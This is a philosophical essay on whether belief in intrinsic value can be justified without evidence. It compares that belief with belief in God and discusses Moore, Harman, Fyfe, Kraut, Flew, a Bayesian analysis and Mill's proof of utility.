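# Can belief in intrinsic value be justified without evidence? The comparison with belief in God

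## Intrinsic value and what counts as evidence for it

Intrinsic value is the value a thing has in itself, not as a means to something else. Philosophers since Plato have argued about which things have it, often proposing pleasure, knowledge, friendship and beauty. Fewer have asked whether anything has it at all. Some atheists think that nothing does, for the same reason that they do not believe in God, because neither is needed to explain anything we observe, including human behaviour. Gilbert Harman made this type of argument against moral facts in 1977. In *Korsgaard Two Value Distinctions* (2017), Alonzo Fyfe, who blogs as Atheist Ethicist, denies that intrinsic value exists. If they are right, people who reject God for lack of evidence but believe that happiness is good in itself need to explain why they treat the two beliefs differently.

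An ordinary conversation can lead to the idea of intrinsic value. If we ask a woman why she is setting her alarm for six, she may say that she has a train to catch. She takes the train to get to work, and she works to earn money, which this year will pay for a week by the sea with her sister. If we ask what the week by the sea is for, she gives a different kind of answer. She may say that it will make her happy, or just that she wants to go. If we then ask what being happy is for, she will probably think we have misunderstood the word.

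The alarm, the train and the wages have instrumental value, meaning they are worth having because of what they lead to. Her chain of reasons stops at happiness, or getting what she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives a similar chain, which starts with helping people in need and ends with the answer "It just is good that people be pleased." That answer is a claim about what is good, whereas she only reported what she wants. Someone could fully believe her report and still doubt the claim.

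### Three senses of "intrinsic value"

O'Neill (1992), in *The Varieties of Intrinsic Value*, found that writers on environmental ethics use "intrinsic value" in three senses and often shift between them. The first is non-instrumental value, which, on the least demanding reading, a thing has if somebody cares about it as an end. The second is value that depends only on a thing's internal nature. The third is value that a thing has regardless of what anyone thinks or feels about it.

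The use of "intrinsic value" to mean value that depends on a thing's internal nature goes back to the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore. His *The Conception of Intrinsic Value* (1922) called a kind of value intrinsic when a thing's having it "depends solely on the intrinsic nature of the thing in question". Two exactly similar things must then have exactly the same intrinsic value, wherever they are. By contrast, the philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested that the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation may be good for its own sake, though a perfect copy would lack its history and so presumably its value. Korsgaard's *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983) had already complained that philosophers conflate the contrast between ends and means with the contrast between value that a thing has in itself and value that it gets from its relations to other things.

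Independence from attitudes is another separate matter. O'Neill's example is an emotivist, someone who thinks that moral talk only expresses the speaker's feelings. She can consistently want the rain forests to survive after the last human has died. She then values the forests as an end, although she thinks all value comes from human attitudes. Moore has an example in the other direction. Suppose "better" just means "better fitted to survive". Then whether one type of creature is better than another is a biological fact, whatever anyone feels about it. But it does not depend only on the creatures' internal nature, since the other type might have been better fitted to survive under a different climate or different laws of nature.

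Believers in intrinsic value and sceptics disagree about whether anything has value independent of attitudes. Both accept that people, like the woman with the alarm clock, care about some things as ends. The sceptics deny that anything would be worth caring about if nobody cared about it or ever would. The claim they deny also includes an "ought". Darwall (2003), in *Moore, Normativity, and Intrinsic Value*, takes Moore's view to be that whatever has intrinsic value ought to exist for its own sake, and facts about what people happen to want can't settle whether that is so. The comparison with religion goes back at least a century. Moore wrote that many opponents regard the belief as "a superstitious mistake" and feel the same contempt for it as for superstition generally.

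### Realists, error theorists and a rule they share

Moral realism is the view that some claims about value or duty are true regardless of what anyone thinks or feels about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates this independence with a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon whatever we think, and we could all be wrong about it. But its value of $1,000 depends on us, because it would be worth less if everyone thought it worth less. Realists hold that the badness of cruelty, like the diamond's composition, does not depend on what we think.

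Realists disagree about what value facts are. Naturalist realists take them to be natural facts, open to ordinary empirical study. A utilitarian who identifies duty with producing happiness is one example, since happiness is not scientifically mysterious. Robust realists think that value facts are irreducible to anything the sciences describe. David Enoch defends this position in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011) and, as Sepielli notes in a review, states it as a belief in "objective, irreducibly normative truths", where "normative" means having to do with what one ought to do or has reason to do. If somebody proposed to torture a stray dog, a robust realist would say that a complete description of the dog's nerves, its pain and everyone's feelings about it would still leave out the fact that nobody should do it. The border between the two views is not entirely sharp, because philosophers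 often struggle to say what makes a property natural, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* acknowledges.

Error theorists agree with realists about what people are trying to say, but think that what people say is always false. On this view, "stealing is wrong" is an attempt to describe an objective feature of stealing, and it is false because there is no such feature. The theory is usually explained by comparing it with atheism. The atheist takes "God loves you" to be a real attempt to state a truth, and thinks the attempt fails. Most people are error theorists about something. The encyclopedia article *Error theory* gives ghosts and phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released, as widely accepted cases. Someone who rejects intrinsic value need not be an error theorist about value in general, since she may think that values are real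 in the way that prices are.

Many philosophers on all sides accept supervenience, the rule that two situations cannot differ in value without differing in some other respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. A second act could not be right if it matched his in the amount taken, the method, the customers' trust in him, the use of the money and all the consequences. Supervenience describes this pattern but does not explain it, and explaining it is a standing problem for anyone who thinks that the wrongness is something over and above these other facts.

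Value is also hard to test because it never varies alone, so nobody can set up two situations that differ only in value and compare them. This does not by itself show that value is unreal. The temperature of a gas cannot change unless the motion of its molecules does, and nobody concludes that temperature is unreal. But physicists can say what temperature is in terms of that motion, while a robust realist refuses to say what value is in terms of other facts.

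### What evidence can be

Outside philosophy, "evidence" often means physical objects that can be sent to a laboratory. Philosophers use the word much more broadly. Gardiner (2021), in *Evidence*, lists facts, propositions, beliefs, objects and experiences among the candidates, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on evidence acknowledges that much of this would strike ordinary speakers as a category mistake. Three uses of the word are relevant to whether there is any evidence for intrinsic value.

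The most demanding use of "evidence" comes from science, where it means "what confirms or refutes scientific theories" (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Evidence*). An observation usually supports a theory because the theory helps explain it.

An experience in which something seems to be so can also count as evidence. In *Evidentialism*, Feldman and Conee (1985) describe a person with normal eyesight looking at a green lawn in broad daylight. Her belief that there is something green in front of her fits her evidence, which is how the lawn looks, even though she has not compared hypotheses about what might make it look that way.

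The loosest use of "evidence" covers any ground that makes a belief more reasonable. A proof that there is no largest prime number is an excellent ground for believing so, though it includes no observation or experience of primes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evidence* observes that "reason to believe" may be the more natural phrase in such cases, because "evidence" sounds empirical.

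Whether belief in intrinsic value lacks evidence depends on what counts as evidence. If evidence must be an observation that the belief helps to explain, then perhaps the belief has none, which is what the atheists' argument sets out to establish. If an experience in which something seems to be the case is enough, the belief appears to have evidence, at least initially. A person with a bad burn notices that she wants the pain to stop, and the pain also seems bad to her. How far to trust that appearance is an open question. If any ground at all counts, the belief lacks evidence only if every argument for it is worthless, and nobody can know that without examining them. Belief in God is in the same position. Believers point to features of the world that they think God explains, to experiences of God's presence, and to proofs that start from concepts alone, and some hold that the belief needs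 no argument. An atheist who says "there is no evidence for God" has usually addressed only the first of these and may not yet have considered the rest.

### Explanation, parsimony and the burden of proof

The scientific use of "evidence" rests on inference to the best explanation, or abduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) describes it as the use of explanatory reasoning to justify hypotheses. One compares the hypotheses that would account for the facts and believes the one that explains them best. The philosopher Igor Douven's examples include Urbain Le Verrier's discovery of Neptune, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Art of Abduction*. Uranus had strayed from its predicted path. In 1846 Le Verrier worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to pull it off course, and astronomers in Berlin pointed a telescope there and found one.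 Before they looked, Neptune was a posit, meaning something assumed to exist because it would explain something else.

Parsimony is the matching rule about what to leave out. Other things being equal, an account that assumes less is better, and an assumption that explains nothing should be dropped. People usually credit the rule to William of Ockham, but Thomas Aquinas stated a version of it a century earlier, as an objection to his own belief in God. The objection is that whatever fewer principles can account for is not the product of more; since natural causes account for natural effects, and human reason and will account for what people contrive, there is no need to postulate God. With "intrinsic value" in place of "God", this is very nearly the modern argument against intrinsic value. Moore admitted that the belief requires a large addition to what we assume, since intrinsic value would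 be a predicate "extremely different from any we should otherwise have to recognise".

Lacking a reason to believe something does not always justify denying it. Feldman and Conee point out that nobody has any reason to think the number of ducks in the world is even rather than odd, and that the right response is to suspend judgment. By contrast, we should disbelieve in phlogiston, because its only support was that it explained burning, and oxygen explained burning better. A sceptic who concludes that there is no intrinsic value because it explains nothing has to treat value like phlogiston, as something that could have had no support except by explaining what we observe. A believer who has other grounds will dispute that assumption.

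When both sides are short of grounds, the argument tends to turn to who bears the burden of proof. The best-known argument of this kind is by the philosopher Antony Flew. *The Presumption of Atheism* (Flew 1972) argued that debate about God should start from atheism, with the burden of proof on the theist. By "atheist" Flew meant only someone who is not a theist. He called this negative atheism, to distinguish it from the positive assertion that there is no God. His model was the presumption of innocence. A court that presumes innocence does not assume that the accused is innocent, and a guilty verdict does not show that the presumption was a mistake. Flew counted any sufficient reason as "proof", and he allowed that a person may know something without evidence by seeing it for herself. He defended the presumption on the grounds that the inquiry aims at knowledge and knowledge requires grounds,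 so there is no reason to believe until somebody produces them.

Evans, in *A Reply to Flew's "The Presumption of Atheism"* (1972), noted that Flew's presumption requires little of believers. They can keep their faith, just as a prosecutor can stay privately convinced that the defendant is guilty. Copan, in *The Presumptuousness of Atheism*, objects that atheists share the burden, since a lack of good arguments for God would not show that there is no God. That is correct and counts against positive atheism, but Flew's negative atheist never claimed to have shown that there is no God. A harder objection comes from Odoj (2014), who argues in *Is "The Presumption of Atheism" in Fact a Neutral Procedure?* that the strength of evidence a person needs before they may hold a belief depends on their circumstances, so one rule of procedure may not suit everyone.

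Flew's reasoning isn't specific to God, and it would put the burden of proof on anyone who affirms intrinsic value. Moral realists, however, commonly claim that the presumption is in their favor. David Brink, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on anti-realism, holds that we begin as realists about ethics and should give realism up only if it proves to have unacceptable commitments. The article gives a good reason to doubt that a view deserves this presumption because people start out believing it. Most people expect a ball that shoots out of a curved tube to keep curving, but physicists don't have to defer to that expectation. It is also unclear whether common sense has any settled view on whether values are independent of attitudes.

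Flew also said that before anyone could prove God's existence, they needed a concept of God that could apply to something. Believers in intrinsic value face the same demand. Peter Geach argued that nothing is simply good, only good as a thing of some kind. A yellow bird is a bird and is yellow, but a good singer is not a person who sings and is also good. Michael Zimmerman replied that Moore's intrinsic goodness is a particular kind of moral goodness, so anything that has it is good in a certain way rather than simply good.

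Theists can answer the comparison with planets and phlogiston by denying that God is one more item in the world. In the classical tradition to which Aquinas belongs, God is the reason anything in the world exists. Flew himself described the idea of creation as one of "complete, continual and absolute dependence of creature upon Creator". If things depend on God in that way, a full set of natural causes does not make God unnecessary, just as a full explanation, from events at Elsinore, of why Hamlet kills Polonius does not show that the play had no author.

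This is a fair complaint against anyone who looks for God as one would look for the Loch Ness Monster. But belief in God still needs grounds, and Aquinas tried to supply them by answering his own objection with five arguments that the things we observe do require God. A robust realist can similarly complain that nobody ever thought the badness of pain was a further cause of people's behaviour, alongside their nerves and their wants. That would explain why a search among causes doesn't find it, but we would still need some other reason to believe it exists.

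## The argument that intrinsic value is an unneeded posit

The atheists' argument against intrinsic value is usually about happiness or the satisfaction of people's preferences, because these are what people most often call good in themselves.

1. We should believe in a kind of thing only if we need it to explain something we observe.
2. People's beliefs and desires explain what they do, including what they do in pursuit of happiness.
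3. So we do not need the intrinsic value of happiness, or of satisfied preferences, to explain what people do.
4. We do not need it to explain anything else we observe.
5. So belief in it is unjustified, just as belief in God is unjustified if we do not need God to explain anything we observe.

Premise 1 is the explanatory demand, and most of the dispute is about whether to accept it. Premise 2 is common sense about why people act. Suppose the woman who is saving for a week by the sea hears that her employer is offering overtime. If we know that she wants the holiday and believes the extra pay would cover it, we can predict that she will take the overtime. We would make the same prediction whether her happiness was good in itself or had no value at all, provided that she still wanted the holiday.

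Premise 4 is easy to leave out, but it does not follow from the others. We observe more than what people do. A person with a burn also notices how it feels, and the sceptic has to show that we can explain why it feels bad without supposing that it is bad. Even with premise 4, the argument's conclusion is only that belief in intrinsic value is unjustified. Concluding that nothing has intrinsic value would take a further step.

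### Harman's cat and proton

Gilbert Harman's version is about moral judgments rather than actions. In *Ethics and observation*, Harman (1977) asks us to imagine turning a corner and seeing some children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight. We see that this is wrong without having to work it out. Harman is willing to call this an observation. It depends on moral views we already hold, but every observation depends on some theory. Nobody could see that a cat is burning without knowing a good deal about cats and fire.

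He then compares it with a physicist watching a cloud chamber, a sealed container of vapour in which charged particles leave visible trails. The physicist sees a trail and thinks, "There goes a proton." This thought is evidence for the proton because the best explanation of why he had it includes a proton that caused the trail. If his training and expectations (Harman calls them his psychological "set") could explain the thought equally well by themselves, it would not be evidence of a proton.

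Harman thinks this is our situation with the cat. To explain why we judged the act wrong, we have to assume that there were children, petrol and a cat, and that we have a certain moral sensibility. We don't seem to need to assume as well that the act really was wrong. The principle that it is wrong to cause needless suffering may explain why the act was wrong, but it doesn't explain why we thought so.

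Harman considers an apparent exception, in which the children burn the cat because burning it is wrong. He replies that they are moved by their belief that it is wrong, which would move them just as much if it were false. The same reply can be given whenever value seems to explain a choice. If a man leaves a well-paid job "because happiness matters more than money", his believing this is enough to explain his resignation. Nicholas Sturgeon later disputed Harman's claim that moral facts are irrelevant to such explanations. Mathematics, which nobody observes either, passes Harman's test because physicists rely on it to explain what they observe.

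Harman draws the comparison with religion himself. An extreme nihilist, who thinks nothing is right or wrong, wants to abandon morality "just as an atheist abandons religion" after deciding that religious facts explain no observations. Harman admits that this view is very hard to believe, since it implies that nothing was wrong with slavery. But he does not think this refutes it, because a devout person would find atheism hard to believe too. A more moderate nihilist keeps moral language and takes it to express feelings or give commands. On that view, we should not expect "that's wrong" to explain an observation any more than we expect "Alas!" to.

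Harman did not think his argument established nihilism, because he thought the explanatory demand, taken strictly, is "too strong". The average American never explains anything we observe about a particular American, yet there are facts about the average American and we have evidence for them, because we can define them in terms of particular Americans, who do explain what we observe. The case of colours is less clear. A full account of how we see them might mention only surfaces, light and nervous systems. We would then conclude that facts about colour consist in facts about such things, and we would still say that a thing looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue.

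So a kind of fact can survive the test if it consists in other facts that pass it. The goodness of a watch seems to be like this. A watch agrees with the radio time signal because it keeps accurate time, and its goodness as a watch may consist in that. But Harman doubted that moral facts could be explained this way so easily. In one example, a doctor could save five patients by killing a healthy one for his organs. Some people's interests go unmet whatever the doctor does, and nobody has stated precisely which natural fact makes the killing wrong. Harman also thought that we don't find moral facts useful in everyday explanations, as we do colours.

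The argument is therefore a bigger problem for some realists than for others. Naturalist realists can reply that the goodness of happiness is nothing over and above facts we already accept, though they still have to say which facts. Robust realists cannot give this reply, because they hold that value is irreducible.

### Fyfe's denial of intrinsic value

Alonzo Fyfe applies the argument to explanations of action. In *Desirism and Objective Moral Facts* (2012), he asks readers to picture value as a kind of radiation, with charity emitting "goodons" and murder emitting "badons", and says that nothing like this exists. *Caring About "Desires that Tend to Fulfill Other Desires"* (2012) lists both God and intrinsic values as fictions. In it, Fyfe describes how evolution shaped our desires, how desires move us, and how praise and punishment can change them, then asks whether this account needs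 intrinsic value or God. In *On Debating the Rationality of Ends* (2016), he says that he sometimes feels like an atheist taking a degree in theology, and names J. L. Mackie as the most noteworthy philosopher on his side.

Fyfe still thinks that things can matter to people. He takes value to be a relation, as distance is. It is an objective fact that the Earth orbits about 150 million kilometres from the Sun, but neither has that distance by itself. Value, for Fyfe, relates states of affairs to desires. He writes every desire as "a desire that P", where P is its content, and a state of affairs has value for a person if she desires that P and P is true in it. Things can also be useful for bringing such states about, as a can opener is for someone who wants tuna. He recognises no other kinds of value, and he holds that desires are the only reasons for action that exist.

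Fyfe thinks this leaves enough to build a morality on. He is saving for retirement, so he benefits if other people are averse to taking money that isn't theirs. His neighbours benefit from the same aversion, so they all have a reason to encourage it by praising honest people and condemning thieves. There is a fact about which desires people generally have most reason to encourage, and a whole society could get it wrong. This is why he says there are objective moral facts but no objective values.

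Even people who dislike the idea that goodness is a mysterious property may want to make an exception for the satisfaction of desires. The philosopher Chris Heathwood holds that it is intrinsically good for someone to have a desire and believe that it has come true. Fyfe answers him in *Intrinsically vs. Relationally Good Lives* (2010) by describing two universes. In Universe 1, an agent desires that P, and P is true. In Universe 2, P is also true, but there is no agent. P might be the survival of a certain forest, which is all the agent wants. If the fulfilment of desire has intrinsic value, Universe 1 is better because a desire is fulfilled there. But the agent herself has no reason to prefer it, since the forest survives in both. Fyfe accepts that we may prefer Universe 1, but says that we do so because of our own desires, and that without them we would be indifferent too.

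The example makes Fyfe's view clear, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who disagrees with it. It shows that wanting a forest to survive is different from wanting one's desire for its survival to be fulfilled. Someone who believes in intrinsic value can accept this and still say that Universe 1 is better, because she never thought that depended on the agent's preferences. The example also works only when the thing desired could exist without the person who desires it. In Fyfe's later post, a man called Albert desires to be married to Kate, which would be impossible in a universe without Albert.

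Fyfe's second argument against Heathwood uses the experience machine, an imaginary device that makes people believe all their desires are being fulfilled. Many people would refuse to enter it because they want to succeed, not just believe that they have. This is a problem for Heathwood if a good life consists only of believing that one's desires have come true, but not for someone who thinks real success has intrinsic value.

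### What moves people and what they have reason to do

Believers in intrinsic value can object that they never offered it as a cause of anything. Someone who calls happiness good in itself is saying why it is worth pursuing, and we could know everything that makes people pursue it without knowing whether they have good reason to. Eli Horowitz made this objection in comments under Fyfe's *Desirism and Objective Moral Facts*, where he distinguished motivating reasons from normative ones. A motivating reason is what actually moves a person to act, while a normative reason, as philosophers usually understand it, is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it moves anyone.

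His example is a basketball player defending against an opponent who pretends to shoot. The defender wants to block the shot, so he jumps. But jumping too early is bad defence, and players who do it tend to lose. The desire explains why he jumped, but Horowitz argues that it doesn't show that jumping was a good idea, and that morality is about whether we have good reason to act, not why we act.

Fyfe replied that if we keep asking why early jumping is bad, we will eventually reach something that somebody wants. It may be the player, the team's owners or the crowd who want to win, but if nobody wanted anything from basketball, there would be no reason to play it. He said that nobody has ever acted on a normative reason that does not come from a desire, and that such reasons are "like ghosts and angels, a fiction". He thinks that an "ought" that has never changed the path of a single particle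 has no relevance to the real world.

Horowitz made this reply easier than it should have been by defining a normative reason as something that *would* push anyone who knew enough about morality and wanted to be moral. That definition makes a normative reason sound like a cause that happens not to be operating. On the usual definition, a normative reason doesn't have to push anyone, so the fact that none ever has is not an objection. Fyfe's reply then amounts to restating premise 1. He assumes that whatever is real must make a difference to what happens, which his opponent denies.

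But Horowitz's basketball example doesn't show that any standard gives reasons to people who have no interest in meeting it, as intrinsic value would have to. By his own account, bad defence is bad because of how we define the game. A child who wanders onto the court to pick dandelions is defending terribly, but it doesn't follow that she has any reason to defend better. The example does show that a person can fail to meet a standard while doing what she wants, but Fyfe can agree with that.

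Fyfe challenged Horowitz to name an intentional act that beliefs and desires do not explain, then gave one himself. If someone swapped the X and Z keys on his keyboard, he would sometimes type "Alonxo" out of habit, even though he knew about the swap and wanted to type his name. He said the habit explains the X without giving him any reason to type it. Horowitz accused him of contradicting himself by admitting that habits matter in explaining what people do. Fyfe answered that a habit is a causal reason and a desire is a goal-reason. This removes the contradiction, and it means he accepts a distinction between what causes an action and what gives someone a reason for it.

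Fyfe puts desires on the reason-giving side because they set goals, but one can still ask why having a goal gives a person any reason to pursue it. If a smoker wishes he did not want cigarettes, Fyfe can say that he has stronger or more numerous desires that count against that want, which seems right. But suppose another smoker doesn't care what happens to him after the age of fifty, and none of his other desires would lead him to care. On Fyfe's view he has no reason of his own to stop, although other people may have reasons to try to change what he wants. Anyone who is sure that he does have a reason has some ground for believing in reasons that do not come from desires. But that ground is a judgment about the case, and we do not need it to explain anything the smoker does.

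### Kraut on absolute goodness

Suppose the objection succeeds and the job of intrinsic value is to justify action. Richard Kraut argues in *Against Absolute Goodness* (2011) that it isn't needed for that either. By "absolute goodness" he means being good, full stop, as opposed to good for someone or good of a kind, like a good toaster. He thinks the phrase makes sense but that nothing is good in this way. In a review of the book, also titled *Against Absolute Goodness*, Arpaly (2013) reports that he compares absolute goodness with phlogiston, because other concepts serve every purpose anyone might want it for.

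One of his examples is smoking, which is bad for the smoker, and that is a reason to stop. If we say that it is also bad absolutely, we do not seem to add a second reason. Treating this as a second reason would count the same pain twice and give it too much weight. *In defence of good simpliciter* (Cosker-Rowland, 2015) sets out the reasoning in steps. In many cases, an action's being absolutely good seems to add no reason to the one we already have from its being good for us. The best explanation of this is that absolute goodness never gives anyone a reason to do anything, and the best explanation of that is that nothing is absolutely good. Like the atheists' argument, this one rejects something as unneeded, in this case because it is not needed to justify actions.

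Kraut is much less sceptical than Fyfe. He believes that things can be objectively good or bad for people and animals, and not just as a means to something else. If something can be good for a person because it helps her to flourish, whether or not anyone desires it, then it has a kind of value that Fyfe says does not exist. But Kraut rejects the further property that Moore believed in.

Cosker-Rowland answers that Kraut's observation is true but his explanation of it is wrong. Derek Parfit pointed out that if a medicine is the safest, the most effective and the best, we do not have three reasons to take it, because its being the best just sums up the other two facts. In the same way, the fact that a holiday would be pleasant is a reason to go, and saying that it would be good for you, or good absolutely, adds nothing to that reason. The double counting Kraut objects to would therefore be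 a mistake with either kind of goodness, so it gives him no ground for keeping one and dropping the other. Goodness might still help make pleasure a reason, just as a promise gives you a reason to keep it only if nobody forced you to make it, even though the absence of force is not an extra reason to keep it.

Arpaly has a similar doubt about goodness of a kind. Kraut thinks "it's a good play" is useful when recommending a play, while "it's good, full stop" is useless. But he accepts that once someone has praised the characters and the dialogue, "and it's a good play" adds no further reason to go. Arpaly also asks why it matters that people flourish when it hardly matters whether crabgrass does. If being good for something means helping it to flourish, then fertiliser is good for crabgrass, and we seem to need some other idea to explain why nobody should care. Kraut could say that we have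 reasons to help people flourish, but Arpaly is not sure that this would be enough.

Cosker-Rowland also gives a case where absolute goodness seems to give us a reason when nothing else does. Suppose that a rainforest is good absolutely, and that the only person who would benefit from its survival is an evil man we do not care about. We still seem to have a reason to hope that it survives. This is less convincing than it looks, because a rainforest is full of animals, and Kraut thinks that things can be good for animals. To avoid this objection, the example would need something like a beautiful canyon with nothing living in it. Many people would want the canyon to survive, but Fyfe would attribute any apparent reason to that desire.

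The most direct Moorean answer uses Kraut's argument against "good for" instead. In *Against 'Good For'/'Well-Being', for 'Simply Good'*, Hurka (2020) asks what "good for" adds to ethics. Someone might argue that we ought to promote what is good, that only what is good for individuals is good, that only pleasure is good for individuals, and therefore that we ought to promote only pleasure. But she could reach the same conclusion without mentioning "good for", by saying that only pleasure is good. Hurka thinks that "simply good", his term for Kraut's absolute goodness, does add something to ethics. On the Moorean view, a thing's being good explains why we ought to desire it, and not the reverse.

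Orsi (2013), in *How to Be a Friend of Absolute Goodness*, makes a related distinction between a reason for an action and whatever explains why it is a reason. The pleasure of a holiday is the reason to go, and the goodness of pleasure may be what makes it a reason. Tucker (2017), in *The Concept of Intrinsic Goodness*, argues that since Moore took goodness to be indefinable, we should judge the concept by how well his whole theory works with it.

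These replies give goodness something to explain, namely reasons that do not come from desires, but we do not observe such reasons. The replies may work against Kraut, who already believes that people have these reasons. They have no force against Fyfe, who denies that the reasons exist and so has no need to explain them. Even someone who accepts them could say that the pleasantness of a holiday is a reason to take it and that nothing further makes it one. The dispute between Kraut and the Mooreans is still open. Abma's *Good‐For and Good‐Simpliciter* surveys the arguments that one or the other concept is incoherent or superfluous and finds that they have not settled the matter.

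### How much a lack of evidence should lower belief

Suppose that Harman and Fyfe are right, and that people would behave just as they do whether or not happiness had intrinsic value. How much should this lower someone's confidence that it does? We can work this out with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. If H is the hypothesis and E is the evidence, then

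P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ [P(H) × P(E given H) + P(not-H) × P(E given not-H)].

P(H) is the prior, which is how probable the hypothesis was before the evidence came in.

Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.3 to the hypothesis that happiness has intrinsic value. She then considers that people everywhere pursue happiness, which she thinks had a probability of 0.9 whether the hypothesis is true or false. Her new probability is 0.3 × 0.9 ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.9), which is 0.27 ÷ 0.90, or 0.3 again. Any other figure in place of 0.9 would cancel out in the same way. So the fact that people pursue happiness gives her no reason to believe or doubt that happiness has intrinsic value.

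Now suppose that she also gives God a prior of 0.3, but expects that God would probably leave some trace, perhaps by making sick people recover faster when strangers pray for them. She puts the probability that a trial would find this effect at 0.6 if God exists and 0.1 if not, since a trial can produce a misleading result by chance. Researchers run the trial and find no effect. The probability of that result was 0.4 if God exists and 0.9 if not, so her new probability that God exists is 0.3 × 0.4 ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.12 ÷ 0.75 = 0.16. If the trial had found the effect, her probability would have risen to 0.72.

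These numbers are invented, but the contrast does not depend on them. A failed search can count against a hypothesis only if a successful one would have counted for it. Her belief in God led her to expect a result that didn't occur. Her belief in intrinsic value gave her no expectations about behaviour, so nothing people do could count for or against it. Other conceptions of God or value would give different results. A God who created the world and never interfered with it would not affect the trial, so the probability of that God would stay at 0.3. And if she were a realist who thought people were slightly more likely to pursue happiness if it really was good, with a probability of 0.9 rather than 0.8, then seeing them pursue it would raise her belief in intrinsic value a little, to about 0.33.

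The atheists' argument therefore has to rely on parsimony, which affects the prior, rather than on a failure to find intrinsic value in human behaviour. Someone who thinks we need very good grounds for believing in a whole new kind of fact might start with a prior of 0.01 instead of 0.3, and human behaviour would not change that probability. This should worry robust realists more than naturalists, because naturalists do not think value is a new kind of fact.

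The rules of probability don't determine how we should divide our confidence between the believer in intrinsic value and the sceptic. The believer's view, that people have desires and there is intrinsic value, can't be more probable than the claim that people have desires, because it adds a further claim. But the same is true of the sceptic's view, that people have desires and there is *no* intrinsic value.

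A better reason for a low prior is that many different things could have intrinsic value. If human behaviour would be the same whether or not happiness had intrinsic value, it would presumably also be the same if only granite had it, or only suffering. These hypotheses exclude one another, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, and human behaviour doesn't help us choose between them. Someone who gives happiness a probability of 0.3 and granite almost none needs another reason to treat them so differently. She might point to what happiness feels like, or say that its goodness is obvious when she thinks about it. If neither is evidence, she has no more reason to believe that happiness has intrinsic value than that granite does.

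## What desire and behaviour show about value

The best-known argument for the value of happiness starts from the fact that people desire it. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), the philosopher John Stuart Mill held that the "sole evidence" anyone can give that a thing is desirable is that people desire it. He compared desire with sight and hearing, arguing that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it. But if people would pursue happiness whether or not it was good, their pursuit of it seems to be poor evidence that it is good.

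Miller (2019), in *John Stuart Mill's Proof of the Principle of Utility*, divides Mill's argument into three steps. First, people desire their own happiness, so happiness is desirable as an end. Second, each person's happiness is a good to that person, so the general happiness is a good to everyone taken together. Third, people desire nothing else for its own sake, so nothing else is desirable as an end. For the argument to work, desire must be a sign of value, and happiness must be the only thing people ultimately want.

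### "Desirable" and "visible"

Moore thought the comparison with sight was a blunder. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he pointed out that "visible" means able to be seen, while "desirable" means "what ought to be desired or deserves to be desired", just as "detestable" means deserving to be detested. If being desired made a thing good, no desire could be bad, and a man's longing to see his rival's house burn down would show that the fire was desirable. Moore concluded that Mill had taken "good" to mean "desired". In that case, "we ought to desire happiness because we do desire it" means only that we desire it because we desire it.

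Moore is right about what the words mean, but Mill probably did not make this mistake. Mill says that nobody can prove claims about ultimate ends in the ordinary sense, but Macleod (2013), in *Was Mill a Noncognitivist?*, points out that he still thought there could be evidence about them. We cannot derive the general reliability of memory from anything more basic either, yet we are not unreasonable to rely on it. Miller notices that Mill writes of the "only proof" that a thing is visible but the "sole evidence" that it is desirable. Evidence can mislead, so Mill can admit that some desires are bad.

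Orsi, in *Mill's Proof and the Guise of the Good*, draws on several scholars to work out how desire could be evidence:

1. If we desire something, it appears desirable to us.
2. The way things appear is normally some evidence of the way they are, though other evidence may outweigh it.
3. We desire our own happiness as an end.
4. So we have some evidence that our own happiness is desirable as an end.

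On this reading, Mill's inference is like going from "that looks red" to "that is red". Orsi credits the comparison to Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, who defends Mill's argument in *Mill's "Proof" of the Principle of Utility*. Boone (2025), in *Desire as a Way of Knowing What Is Good*, goes further and takes Mill to mean that desire is, or closely resembles, a faculty for perceiving the good. Like sight, it can make mistakes, and a second look can correct them.

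Orsi admits that this does not justify the word "sole". If nobody were averse to destroying trees for fun, there might still be other evidence that it was bad. Premise 1 is also open to doubt. Mill himself described people at the edge of a precipice who feel a strong impulse to throw themselves off, although falling does not appear good to them in any way. Orsi answers that such an impulse is not really a desire.

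A sceptic is more likely to attack premise 2. We trust our eyes about tomatoes partly because we know how a tomato's surface affects light and how light affects the eye, so we have reason to think an unripe tomato would look different. Nobody has a comparable account of how the goodness of happiness makes us want it. Our desire for happiness is evidence that happiness is good only if we would be less likely to want it if it were not good. Harman and Fyfe would say we would want it just as much.

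Miller offers a reason to disagree. Everybody wants happiness, so if it were not desirable, the whole human race would be wrong about the same thing, and that may be hard to believe. But widespread agreement is weak evidence when everyone could have been misled in the same way. For example, almost everybody sees the moon as larger near the horizon, though its size doesn't change. Theists have argued similarly that so many peoples could not have believed in gods unless the belief were at least partly true, and atheists answer that they can explain the belief without any gods. An atheist who gives that answer can't treat the universal desire for happiness as evidence of its value without saying why the desire can't be explained in a similar way, without assuming that happiness is valuable.

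Moore is not obviously better off than Mill. To find out what has intrinsic value, he imagined a thing existing entirely by itself and asked whether it would be good. Westacott (1994), in *Some objections to an objectivist conception of intrinsic value*, objects that this amounts to consulting Moore's own values. Westacott then imagines a world in which the laws of psychology make people regard whatever is intrinsically good as bad, and asks how we know that we are not like them, since they could agree with one another as much as we do. A believer in intrinsic value might reply that it is simpler to suppose that our judgments match the facts, but Westacott answers that it is simpler still to suppose that there are no such facts. The believer can also reply that we do not usually have to rule out every way of being deceived before trusting an appearance. But that defends trusting appearances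 in general, and wanting something is at best an unusual kind of appearance.

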